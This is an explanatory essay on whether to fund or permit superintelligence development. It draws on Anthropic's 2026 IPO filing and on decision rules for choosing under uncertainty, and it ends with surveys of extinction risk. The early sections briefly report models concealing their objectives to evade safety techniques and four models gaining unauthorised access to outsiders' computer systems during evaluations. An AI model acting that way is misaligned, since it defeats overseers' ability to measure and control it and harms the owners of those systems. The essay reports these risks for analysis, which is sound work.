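# Deciding Whether to Invest in Building AI Far Smarter Than Humans

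## The investment decision and who makes it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying. The people who fund, run and regulate these companies must decide now whether to invest in the attempt and whether to allow it, without knowing how likely it is to end in catastrophe or how large the benefits would be if it went well.

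The gains are usually compared to those from a transformative technology, one that changes the whole economy, such as steam power or electricity. AI could become transformative well short of superintelligence, and a superintelligence that never left the laboratory would not be transformative. The worst possible loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow might count even if it killed nobody.

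### A share sale with an extinction warning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the decision to public investors on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The filing was the prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A prospectus must describe the risks to buyers, and Anthropic's risk section took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's prospectus.

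Most of the attention went to Anthropic's warning that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News, in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), quotes the passage in full. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic added that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

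A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. Companies disclose remote dangers partly because a shareholder who lost money over an undisclosed one could sue. But they also have shares to sell, which gives them a reason to understate those dangers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". A reader can safely conclude from the filing that the sellers think the outcome is possible, and that some of the concern comes from inside the company.

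Anthropic was more specific about safety measures. It told investors that its success depends on having the most capable models, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards, as Mills reports. It called its existing safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already bypassed them. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Nolan quotes the company as saying that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to decide later with better information, because the evidence about safety could get worse as the systems get stronger.

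The financial warnings centre on computing power, which AI companies buy or lease years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing when it filed its S-1, and to as much as $750 billion including leased chips. It owes much of this whether or not anyone uses the machines, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. By the amended filing of 10 November, the total had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), or about $68 billion at an annual rate, which is less than the commitments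 due in those twelve months. The plan works only if revenue keeps growing, as it has so far, from $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

None of this deterred buyers. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It was the largest IPO in history, and the shares opened the next morning at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

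AI systems are already capable enough that investors and governments face this decision now. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. During cybersecurity evaluations, four of them gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. In its amendment of 2 November, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, an investor or government that waits for superintelligence before deciding will have left the decision to others.

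### Investor, developer, government

An individual investor controls little beyond their own money. They can fund the company, abstain, wait for the price or the evidence to change, or put the money towards lowering the risk, for instance through a firm or charity that works on AI safety. Buying shares brings little say in how the company is run. The shares on offer amounted to about a twentieth of Anthropic ($81.3 billion out of $1.5 trillion) and carry one vote each, whereas a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Abstaining also achieves little, at least for one investor acting alone, because Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the sale, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

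Some investors have more than one interest in the outcome. Google is among seven partners that agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. Anthropic has also promised Google about $121.3 billion for cloud computing, so Google could profit from the build-out even if the shares did badly. An ordinary shareholder has only the shares and can lose no more money than they cost, which is one reason an investor's losses differ from society's.

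The developer decides whether to train stronger systems and how fast. Anthropic's managers and directors can build them, delay, abandon that line of work, or move money and computing power from capabilities to safety. Their earlier promises make some of these options expensive, and every dollar they commit to computing makes a pause more expensive. According to EconoTimes, chief executive Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. It loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little and cannot pay its bills if it arranges too much. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This planning reduces the risk of bankruptcy but not the danger that the systems work as well as hoped and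 then escape control.

Competition further limits the developer's choice. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In his view, the company expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this, and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives the directors somewhat more freedom to give up profit for safety than Mowshowitz's account suggests, though their duty does not specify how much profit to give up.

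A government can change everyone else's options. It can permit, tax, subsidise, delay or forbid the work, make safety spending compulsory, and fund safety research with public money. It can also take over development itself, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

The US government's best-known dispute with Anthropic in 2026 concerns how the state may use existing models, so its outcome will not settle whether anyone may build much stronger ones. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation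 in September. A group of California nonprofits has taken the question of building stronger models to court. Their complaint, which EconoTimes reported in November, names five groups of developers and seeks to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems.

The three parties also count different losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers harms such as job losses and rogue agents only where they might cost Anthropic money. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors. People who own no shares and build no models have to rely on a government to take their losses into account.

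### Weighing the outcomes

Each of these decision-makers faces a risk profile: the full range of possible outcomes of a choice, with whatever is known of their probabilities and of who bears them. The standard way to boil a risk profile down to one number is expected utility, which is the value of each outcome times its probability, summed over all outcomes:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each p is a probability and each u is a utility, a number for how good the decision-maker considers the outcome. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, since a second billion dollars usually matters less to its owner than the first.

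Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a superintelligence project. It assigns a utility of 100 to the world as it stands and 0 to an existential catastrophe. Forbidding the project gives a certain utility of 100. Allowing it gives the following prospects, with figures invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 0.70 | 150 | 105 |
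| Little change | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | | 130 |

Since 130 is more than 100, the rule favours permission despite a one-in-twenty chance of the worst outcome. But the answer is sensitive to both the chance of catastrophe and the size of the gain. If the chance of catastrophe is p, and every increase in p comes out of the chance of a large gain, the expected utility is 150 × (0.75 − p) + 25, or 137.5 − 150p. This falls to 100 when p reaches 0.25, and above that the rule favours a ban. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.05 but the good outcome is worth less than about 107, the project is again worse than leaving things alone.

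At p = 0.25, the rule rates a safe world and a one-in-four chance of ending it as equally good, but many people would still refuse that gamble. They might think the table's utilities are wrong, because extinction is far worse relative to the present than 0 is relative to 100. Or they might reject the rule itself because they think no average over outcomes can justify such a bet. Better numbers could answer the first objection but not the second.

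With or without the rule, the decision depends on two unknowns, one of which is the chance of catastrophe. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, a colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. Both estimates are personal judgements. In the example above, the expected utility of going ahead is 122.5 at a 10% chance of catastrophe, comfortably better than a ban, but 100 at 25%, no better than a ban. The exact break-even point depends on the invented utilities, but a range as wide as Amodei's could include the break-even point in many realistic versions of the calculation.

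The size of the payoff is also unknown. Anthropic predicted in its prospectus that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did, and said it could bring cures for major diseases if people manage it well. The share price reflects only the profit that one company might keep, and even that estimate changed quickly. The first trades put Anthropic on course for a value of $2 trillion, half a trillion more than the evening before, though part of the jump may reflect the discount at which companies commonly sell new shares. Neither valuation includes what customers, patients or rival firms would gain from the technology, or what anyone outside the company would lose.

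## Risk, uncertainty and rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

Calculating expected utility requires a probability for every outcome. In the example of the government and the superintelligence project, the answer changed once the chance of catastrophe passed 25%. Nobody can measure that chance the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued for about a century over how a sensible person should choose in such cases. Some hold that a rational chooser always has probabilities, even when the evidence for them is weak. Others have proposed rules that use no probabilities, or a range of them.

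### Kinds of uncertainty

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because they know every possible outcome and how likely it is. An insurer with decades of fire records is in nearly the same position. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, where a person can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities.

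In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a related quality, ambiguity, which comes in degrees. It depends on how much information people have about the likelihoods, how reliable that information is and how far the sources agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful. Ellsberg expected the results of research and development to be ambiguous.

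Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes or even the list of outcomes. The term is common in climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link climate to the economy, applies it where policymakers cannot assign a particular probability distribution across models or scenarios. Writers use the term loosely, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat ambiguity, deep uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty as synonyms.

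For AI, it matters a good deal whether the list of possible outcomes is complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's term "radical uncertainty" for when people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. Even if we knew the probability of every danger on today's list, we would still not know which dangers the list leaves out.

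In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) sort systems by how well anyone can check claims about them. Engineers can test some existing systems directly and others only in part, and they can judge an unbuilt design of a familiar kind by its predecessors. The paper places superintelligence among systems that are unprecedented in kind, where people have to rely on analogies, historical comparisons and theoretical arguments and cannot check their conclusions against experience.

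The probabilities of different outcomes from superintelligence may not be entirely unknown. If it comes from the same training methods as today's models, experiments on those models count as evidence. The strength of that evidence is disputed, because the results would have to carry over to a system much more capable than the people testing it.

A single investment can also involve several kinds of uncertainty. When Anthropic plans around a 10th-percentile growth scenario, it treats its revenue roughly as a risk, and it has a sales record to base its estimates on. Its chief executive has also estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, but there is no comparable record to base that estimate on.

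### An urn with sixty unknown balls

Ellsberg used a thought experiment to show that people care whether they know the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a player can choose between bets that pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
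| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

When choosing between bets I and II, people most often prefer red. The same people usually prefer black or yellow when choosing between bets III and IV. Each choice makes sense by itself, because red has exactly a one-third chance of winning and black or yellow has exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chances of winning the other two bets are unknown.

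But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the player's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring bet I to bet II means that r is greater than b. Preferring bet IV to bet III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r.

The choices also break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. On the other colors, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

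Many people, including Savage according to Ellsberg, stick to their answers after hearing this argument. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, can lead people to accept slightly worse odds. In another version, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and a second holds them in unknown proportions. Many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred the known urn when its share of winning balls fell to 49%.

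Ellsberg gathered his responses informally. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than people had thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). The entry also gives an explanation from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that is compatible with ordinary probabilities. In everyday bets, the person offering the bet often knows something the other side does not, and people may suspect the same when asked to bet on the urn. That suspicion would be reasonable in a buyer of AI shares, who knows much less about the systems than the seller does.

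### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian expresses all uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person will act on it, so that someone just willing to bet at odds of two to one treats the event as one-third likely. Savage built on the idea in 1954 by proving that a person whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with some definite set of probabilities, even if they never think in numbers. The conditions include the sure-thing principle and complete ordering, which requires that the person can rank any two options.

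On the Bayesian view, decision-makers should use probabilities even when they have no data about superintelligence. The government has to permit the project or forbid it, and forbidding it implies judging that the danger is large enough to justify doing so, given how the government values the outcomes. Ellsberg imagines a Bayesian impatiently objecting that people who dwell on the worst case count the bad possibilities twice, because their best estimate already gives those possibilities their proper weight.

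Ellsberg's cautious chooser answers that the estimate rests on very little evidence. They would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they could lose if it is wrong. Their caution need not be erratic, and Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think it would leave them worse off in the long run.

Savage's theorem does not settle this dispute, because it applies only to people who accept its conditions, and Ellsberg's subjects rejected one of them after thinking it over. The theorem also allows almost any probabilities, so an investor who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion on a whim can still be coherent. Dominitz and Manski call strong beliefs without a credible foundation "incredible certitude", and people who give a single precise probability of catastrophe from superintelligence can easily make this mistake.

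### A range instead of a number

Someone with imprecise probabilities holds a set of probability distributions rather than the single distribution a Bayesian holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds.

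The best argument for imprecise probabilities is that they reflect how much evidence is behind a belief. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A Bayesian is likely to give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. With imprecise probabilities, the first coin gets 0.5 and the second gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Bayesians reply that their method also registers the difference, because one more toss would barely change their estimate for the first coin but could change their estimate for the second a lot. That is true, but it gives them no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin today.

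A range also preserves disagreement that an average would hide. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards would fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a one-third chance of failing and the other gives each a two-thirds chance. The first expert then puts the chance that both fail at 1/9 and the second puts it at 4/9, for an average of 5/18, or about 28%. Their average estimate for each safeguard alone is 50%, and two independent failures at 50% would coincide only 25% of the time. A board that adopted these averages would therefore treat the failures as linked, although neither expert thinks they are.

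The critics' most practical objection is that a person who starts with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 can never learn. Unless the evidence amounts to proof, every final probability between 0 and 1 follows from some starting probability in the range, so the range never narrows. A government that declared itself completely ignorant about the chance of catastrophe would remain just as ignorant after every safety test. Most defenders answer that people should start from a narrower range, which requires some opinions to begin with.

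New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether a statement is true. Someone who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side, then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. Before the toss, the person's probability for heads is exactly 0.5. If the statement lands face up, the coin shows heads only if the statement is true, so the person's probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. Defenders of using ranges accept this result because the person has learned that whether the coin shows heads depends on something they know nothing about.

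The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a sure gain. Suppose a coin may have any bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and another wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A cautious person might refuse each bet when it is offered, although the two together pay $5 for certain. Elga has since acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both. For instance, a person who judges the two bets as one plan will see the sure gain. But anyone who uses a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing between options.

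### Three options and one table

A single example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a government can build superintelligence now, build it after a delay spent on safety research, or never build it. It does not know whether the technology is safe to build now, would be safe only after the delay, or can never be safe. The payoffs below are invented, and 0 represents the world as it is.

| Option | Safe now | Safe only after delay | Never safe |
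|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Build after delay | 80 | 80 | −50 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that one should first reject any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This rules out no options here, because building now is best in the first state, delaying in the second and never building in the third.

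A Bayesian needs probabilities for the three states. The table below gives the expected utilities for three possible opinions, with the probabilities in the same order as the columns above.

| Opinion | Build now | Build after delay | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | 98.5 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Moderate: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 25 | 54 | 0 |
| Pessimist: 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −20 | −11 | 0 |

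The optimist builds now, the moderate delays and the pessimist never builds. Delaying beats building now when the chance that the technology is safe only after a delay is more than 2/13 (about 15%) of the chance that it is safe now. The chance that it can never be safe does not affect that comparison, because in that case both options lose 50. This is an instance of the sure-thing principle. Delaying beats never building when the chance that the technology can never be safe is below 8/13 (about 62%).

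A Bayesian would say that a government that delays acts as if it believed both things. This makes expected utility useful even to people who distrust their own numbers, because they can judge whether their estimate is above or below 62% without giving an exact figure. The main objection is that the three opinions lead to three different policies, and none of the three people has the evidence to show the other two that they are wrong.

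### Looking at the worst case and at regret

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities. The chooser takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. Building now and building after a delay can both end at −50, while never building guarantees 0, so under maximin the government never builds.

Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage, in a 1951 review of Wald's book, objected that maximin is too pessimistic. Under this rule, the government would refuse to build even if the chance of disaster were one in a million and success were worth a million instead of 100. Ellsberg similarly objects that choosing by maximin alone ignores any evidence about the probabilities.

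The maximin result also depends heavily on the zeros in the bottom row. Ellsberg noticed that people often feel confident about a familiar course of action only because they have overlooked its dangers. If a world without superintelligence faced a disaster worth −60 that superintelligence would have prevented, never building would have the worst outcome in the table, and maximin would rule it out.

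Savage suggested comparing options by their regret instead. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Under minimax regret, the chooser takes the option with the smallest maximum regret. For example, if the technology is safe only after a delay, building now yields −50 when the best available payoff was 80, so its regret is 130.

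| Option | Safe now | Safe only after delay | Never safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 130 | 50 | 130 |
| Build after delay | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Never build | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the government delays building. Unlike maximin, which people sometimes confuse it with, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, so never building is not automatically the safe choice.

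The answer depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss is −1000 instead of −50, the largest regret is 1080 for building now and 1000 for building after a delay. It stays at 100 for never building, so minimax regret now favors never building. The choice changes once the loss exceeds 100, the largest gain that could be missed by never building. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the gains are good, minimax regret and maximin therefore lead to the same choice, at least in this table.

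Minimax regret ignores likelihood as completely as maximin does. Unlike maximin, it also lets an option that nobody would choose change the choice between the others. Suppose the loss is the original −50 and the government has a fourth option, spending heavily to adapt the economy to a future without AI, which is worth 60 if the technology can never be safe and −40 otherwise. This option's largest regret is 140, the worst of the four. But its 60 is now the best payoff in the never-safe state, which raises the regret of delay there to 110. Never building still has a largest regret of 100, so the government switches from delay to never building because of an option it does not want. Ellsberg notes that people who choose by regret violate complete ordering, as the government does here.

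### Using a range of probabilities

Maximin gives no weight to evidence about probabilities, and expected utility demands more evidence than anyone may have. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, provided a foundation for a rule in between. The chooser starts with a set C of probability distributions. For each option f, they work out the expected utility under every distribution in C and keep the lowest:

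V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

A person using this rule chooses the option with the highest V, which is its worst expected utility across the probability distributions in C. If C contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility, and if C contains every possible distribution, it is maximin. On Ellsberg's urn, the worst expected payoff is about $33 for red and $0 for black, and about $67 for black or yellow and $33 for red or yellow. The person therefore prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, a pair of choices that no single set of probabilities can explain.

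Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that people choose this way if their preferences meet weaker conditions than the usual ones. In the working-paper version, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, they require that someone who prefers one option to another still prefer it when both are mixed with the same guaranteed payoff. The preference may change if the payoff mixed in is uncertain, because such a mixture can act as a hedge. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a known one-third chance of winning, even though the chance of winning either bet alone is unknown.

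Suppose the government takes the optimist and the moderate seriously, along with every mixture of their opinions. The worst expected utility is 25 for building now, 54 for delay and 0 for never building, so the government delays. If it adds the pessimist, the worst expected utility falls to −20 for building now and −11 for delay, so it never builds. This illustrates the main objection to the rule, which is that the most pessimistic member of the set determines the choice, however few people share that opinion, and the rule provides no way to decide who belongs in the set.

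Ellsberg proposed a compromise that reduces this problem. He used a weight ρ, between 0 and 1, for the chooser's confidence in their best estimate, and scored each option as ρ times its expected utility on that estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected utility. If the moderate's opinion is the best estimate and all three opinions are in the set, delay scores 54ρ − 11(1 − ρ). This is above zero when ρ is more than about 0.17, so a government with even modest confidence in the moderate's opinion would delay, though it would have to choose ρ by judgement.

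Minimax regret can also be used with a range of probabilities, and it leads to less extreme answers. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, knowing only that the probability of illness lies in some interval. In the simple case where treatment neutralises the disease, a doctor following minimax regret chooses treatment if the midpoint of the interval is above the probability at which the two options are equally good.

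The same reasoning applies to a government choosing between delay and never building, where the break-even point is a 62% chance that the technology can never be safe. If that chance lies between 20% and 70%, minimax regret favours delay because the midpoint, 45%, is below break-even. Maxmin expected utility considers only the 70%, which is above break-even, so the government never builds. Two cautious people with the same evidence can therefore disagree if one wants to avoid the worst expected outcome and the other wants to limit how much worse their choice could prove than the alternative.

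### Plans that hold up across models

Analysts who use robust decision making test each plan against many models of the world and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. They can then examine which conditions make it fail. In climate policy, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* counts maximin and minimax regret among the methods, applied to rival models instead of states of the world. One of its examples is a 2012 study in which Iverson applied minimax regret to a well-known model of the climate and the economy without settling how sensitive the climate is to emissions or how much damage warming does.

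The optimist, the moderate and the pessimist can serve as three models. Delay is the best plan only for the moderate, but it falls just 19 points short of the best plan for the optimist and 11 short for the pessimist. Building now falls short by as much as 29 points, and never building by as much as 98.5. Delay is the robust choice because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three, and a government could adopt it without first deciding which of the three people is right. With a loss of −1000, never building becomes the robust choice, because it falls at most 89 points short while delay can fall 676 short.

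The weak point is the word "tolerably", because the choice depends on how large a shortfall a government accepts. A government that accepts a shortfall of 30 could build now or delay, while one that accepts only 10 would find no acceptable plan. A government that insisted on avoiding an expected loss in every model would have to refuse to build. All the models may also be wrong. Manski and two colleagues compared climate policies across six prominent climate models, and Dominitz and Manski concede that there is no justification for thinking any of the six is correct.

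### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every rule so far assumes that the table has a column for every possible state. Dominitz and Manski try to relax this assumption by adding a "residual state", a column for whatever the other columns leave out. They give each state a degree of membership between 0, for impossible, and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the chooser can take unknown states more seriously without taking the known ones less seriously. Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but the chooser may be willing to set limits on how much better one option could be than another there. For minimax regret, they multiply the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership.

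Suppose the government gives the three listed states a membership of 1 and the residual state 0.5. It assumes that in the residual state both ways of building turn out equally well, and that never building is better than either by between 0 and 240. The largest weighted regret of delay then rises from 50 to 0.5 × 240 = 120, while building now stays at 130 and never building at 100. The government therefore switches from delay to never building, entirely because of outcomes it cannot describe.

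Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle, which favours safe options over those that could bring nasty surprises, as an assumption of this kind. It works only if most surprises are unpleasant. Superintelligence could also bring benefits or prevent disasters that nobody has foreseen. If the government allows that building might be better by up to 300 in the residual state, the weighted regret of never building rises to 150, and delay is the best choice again. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a degree of membership for the unknown. Limits on how good or bad the unknown could be are at least as hard to defend.

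## What is known about the probability of catastrophe

Someone who uses a range of probabilities for catastrophe instead of a single number still has to choose its endpoints. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so people make estimates by asking experts, breaking the path to catastrophe into steps, or observing existing systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

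### Asking AI researchers

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked about half of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

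The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. Half the answers were 5% or lower, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. In the earlier example of a government deciding on a superintelligence project, a ban became the better choice above 25%, so some of these researchers' answers would favor a ban and others would not.

The median also depended on the wording of the question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that it was 5% for one question and 10% for another. The 10% came from researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked about one cause, human inability to control future AI systems. AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment in other ways too, so this cause alone cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted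 themselves, but the answers are rough impressions at best, since the median doubled when the question was narrower.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure and divided they are. Their mid-2024 survey, which drew 4,260 usable responses, included an open question about what worried respondents most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that have already begun. But it does suggest that extinction isn't the main worry of most researchers who give such an estimate.

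Estimates depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Before a public debate on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was in the 40–60% range. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk. A commenter on the survey pointed out that the summit selects heavily for people with similar beliefs. People who think the danger is negligible rarely attend such events or make a career of preventing it.

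Company insiders know more about the newest systems, but they too chose their work partly because of their beliefs, and many of them own shares. After a researcher resigned in September, a colleague put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) identifies that colleague as Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. The same article reports Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive and recover from. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

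*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was also 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence for the figure because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which include the human estimates, so their answers are far from independent.

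### Newer panels and what they count as a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 international experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic results within five years above 10% if companies and governments carry on as usual.

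The study counted harms much smaller than extinction, which makes its estimate look far more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, an outcome qualified if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about nine times that $100 billion on computing. An investor or insurer could use these estimates, but they are of little use to a government assessing the risk of extinction.

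The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions about world events. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios.

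| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

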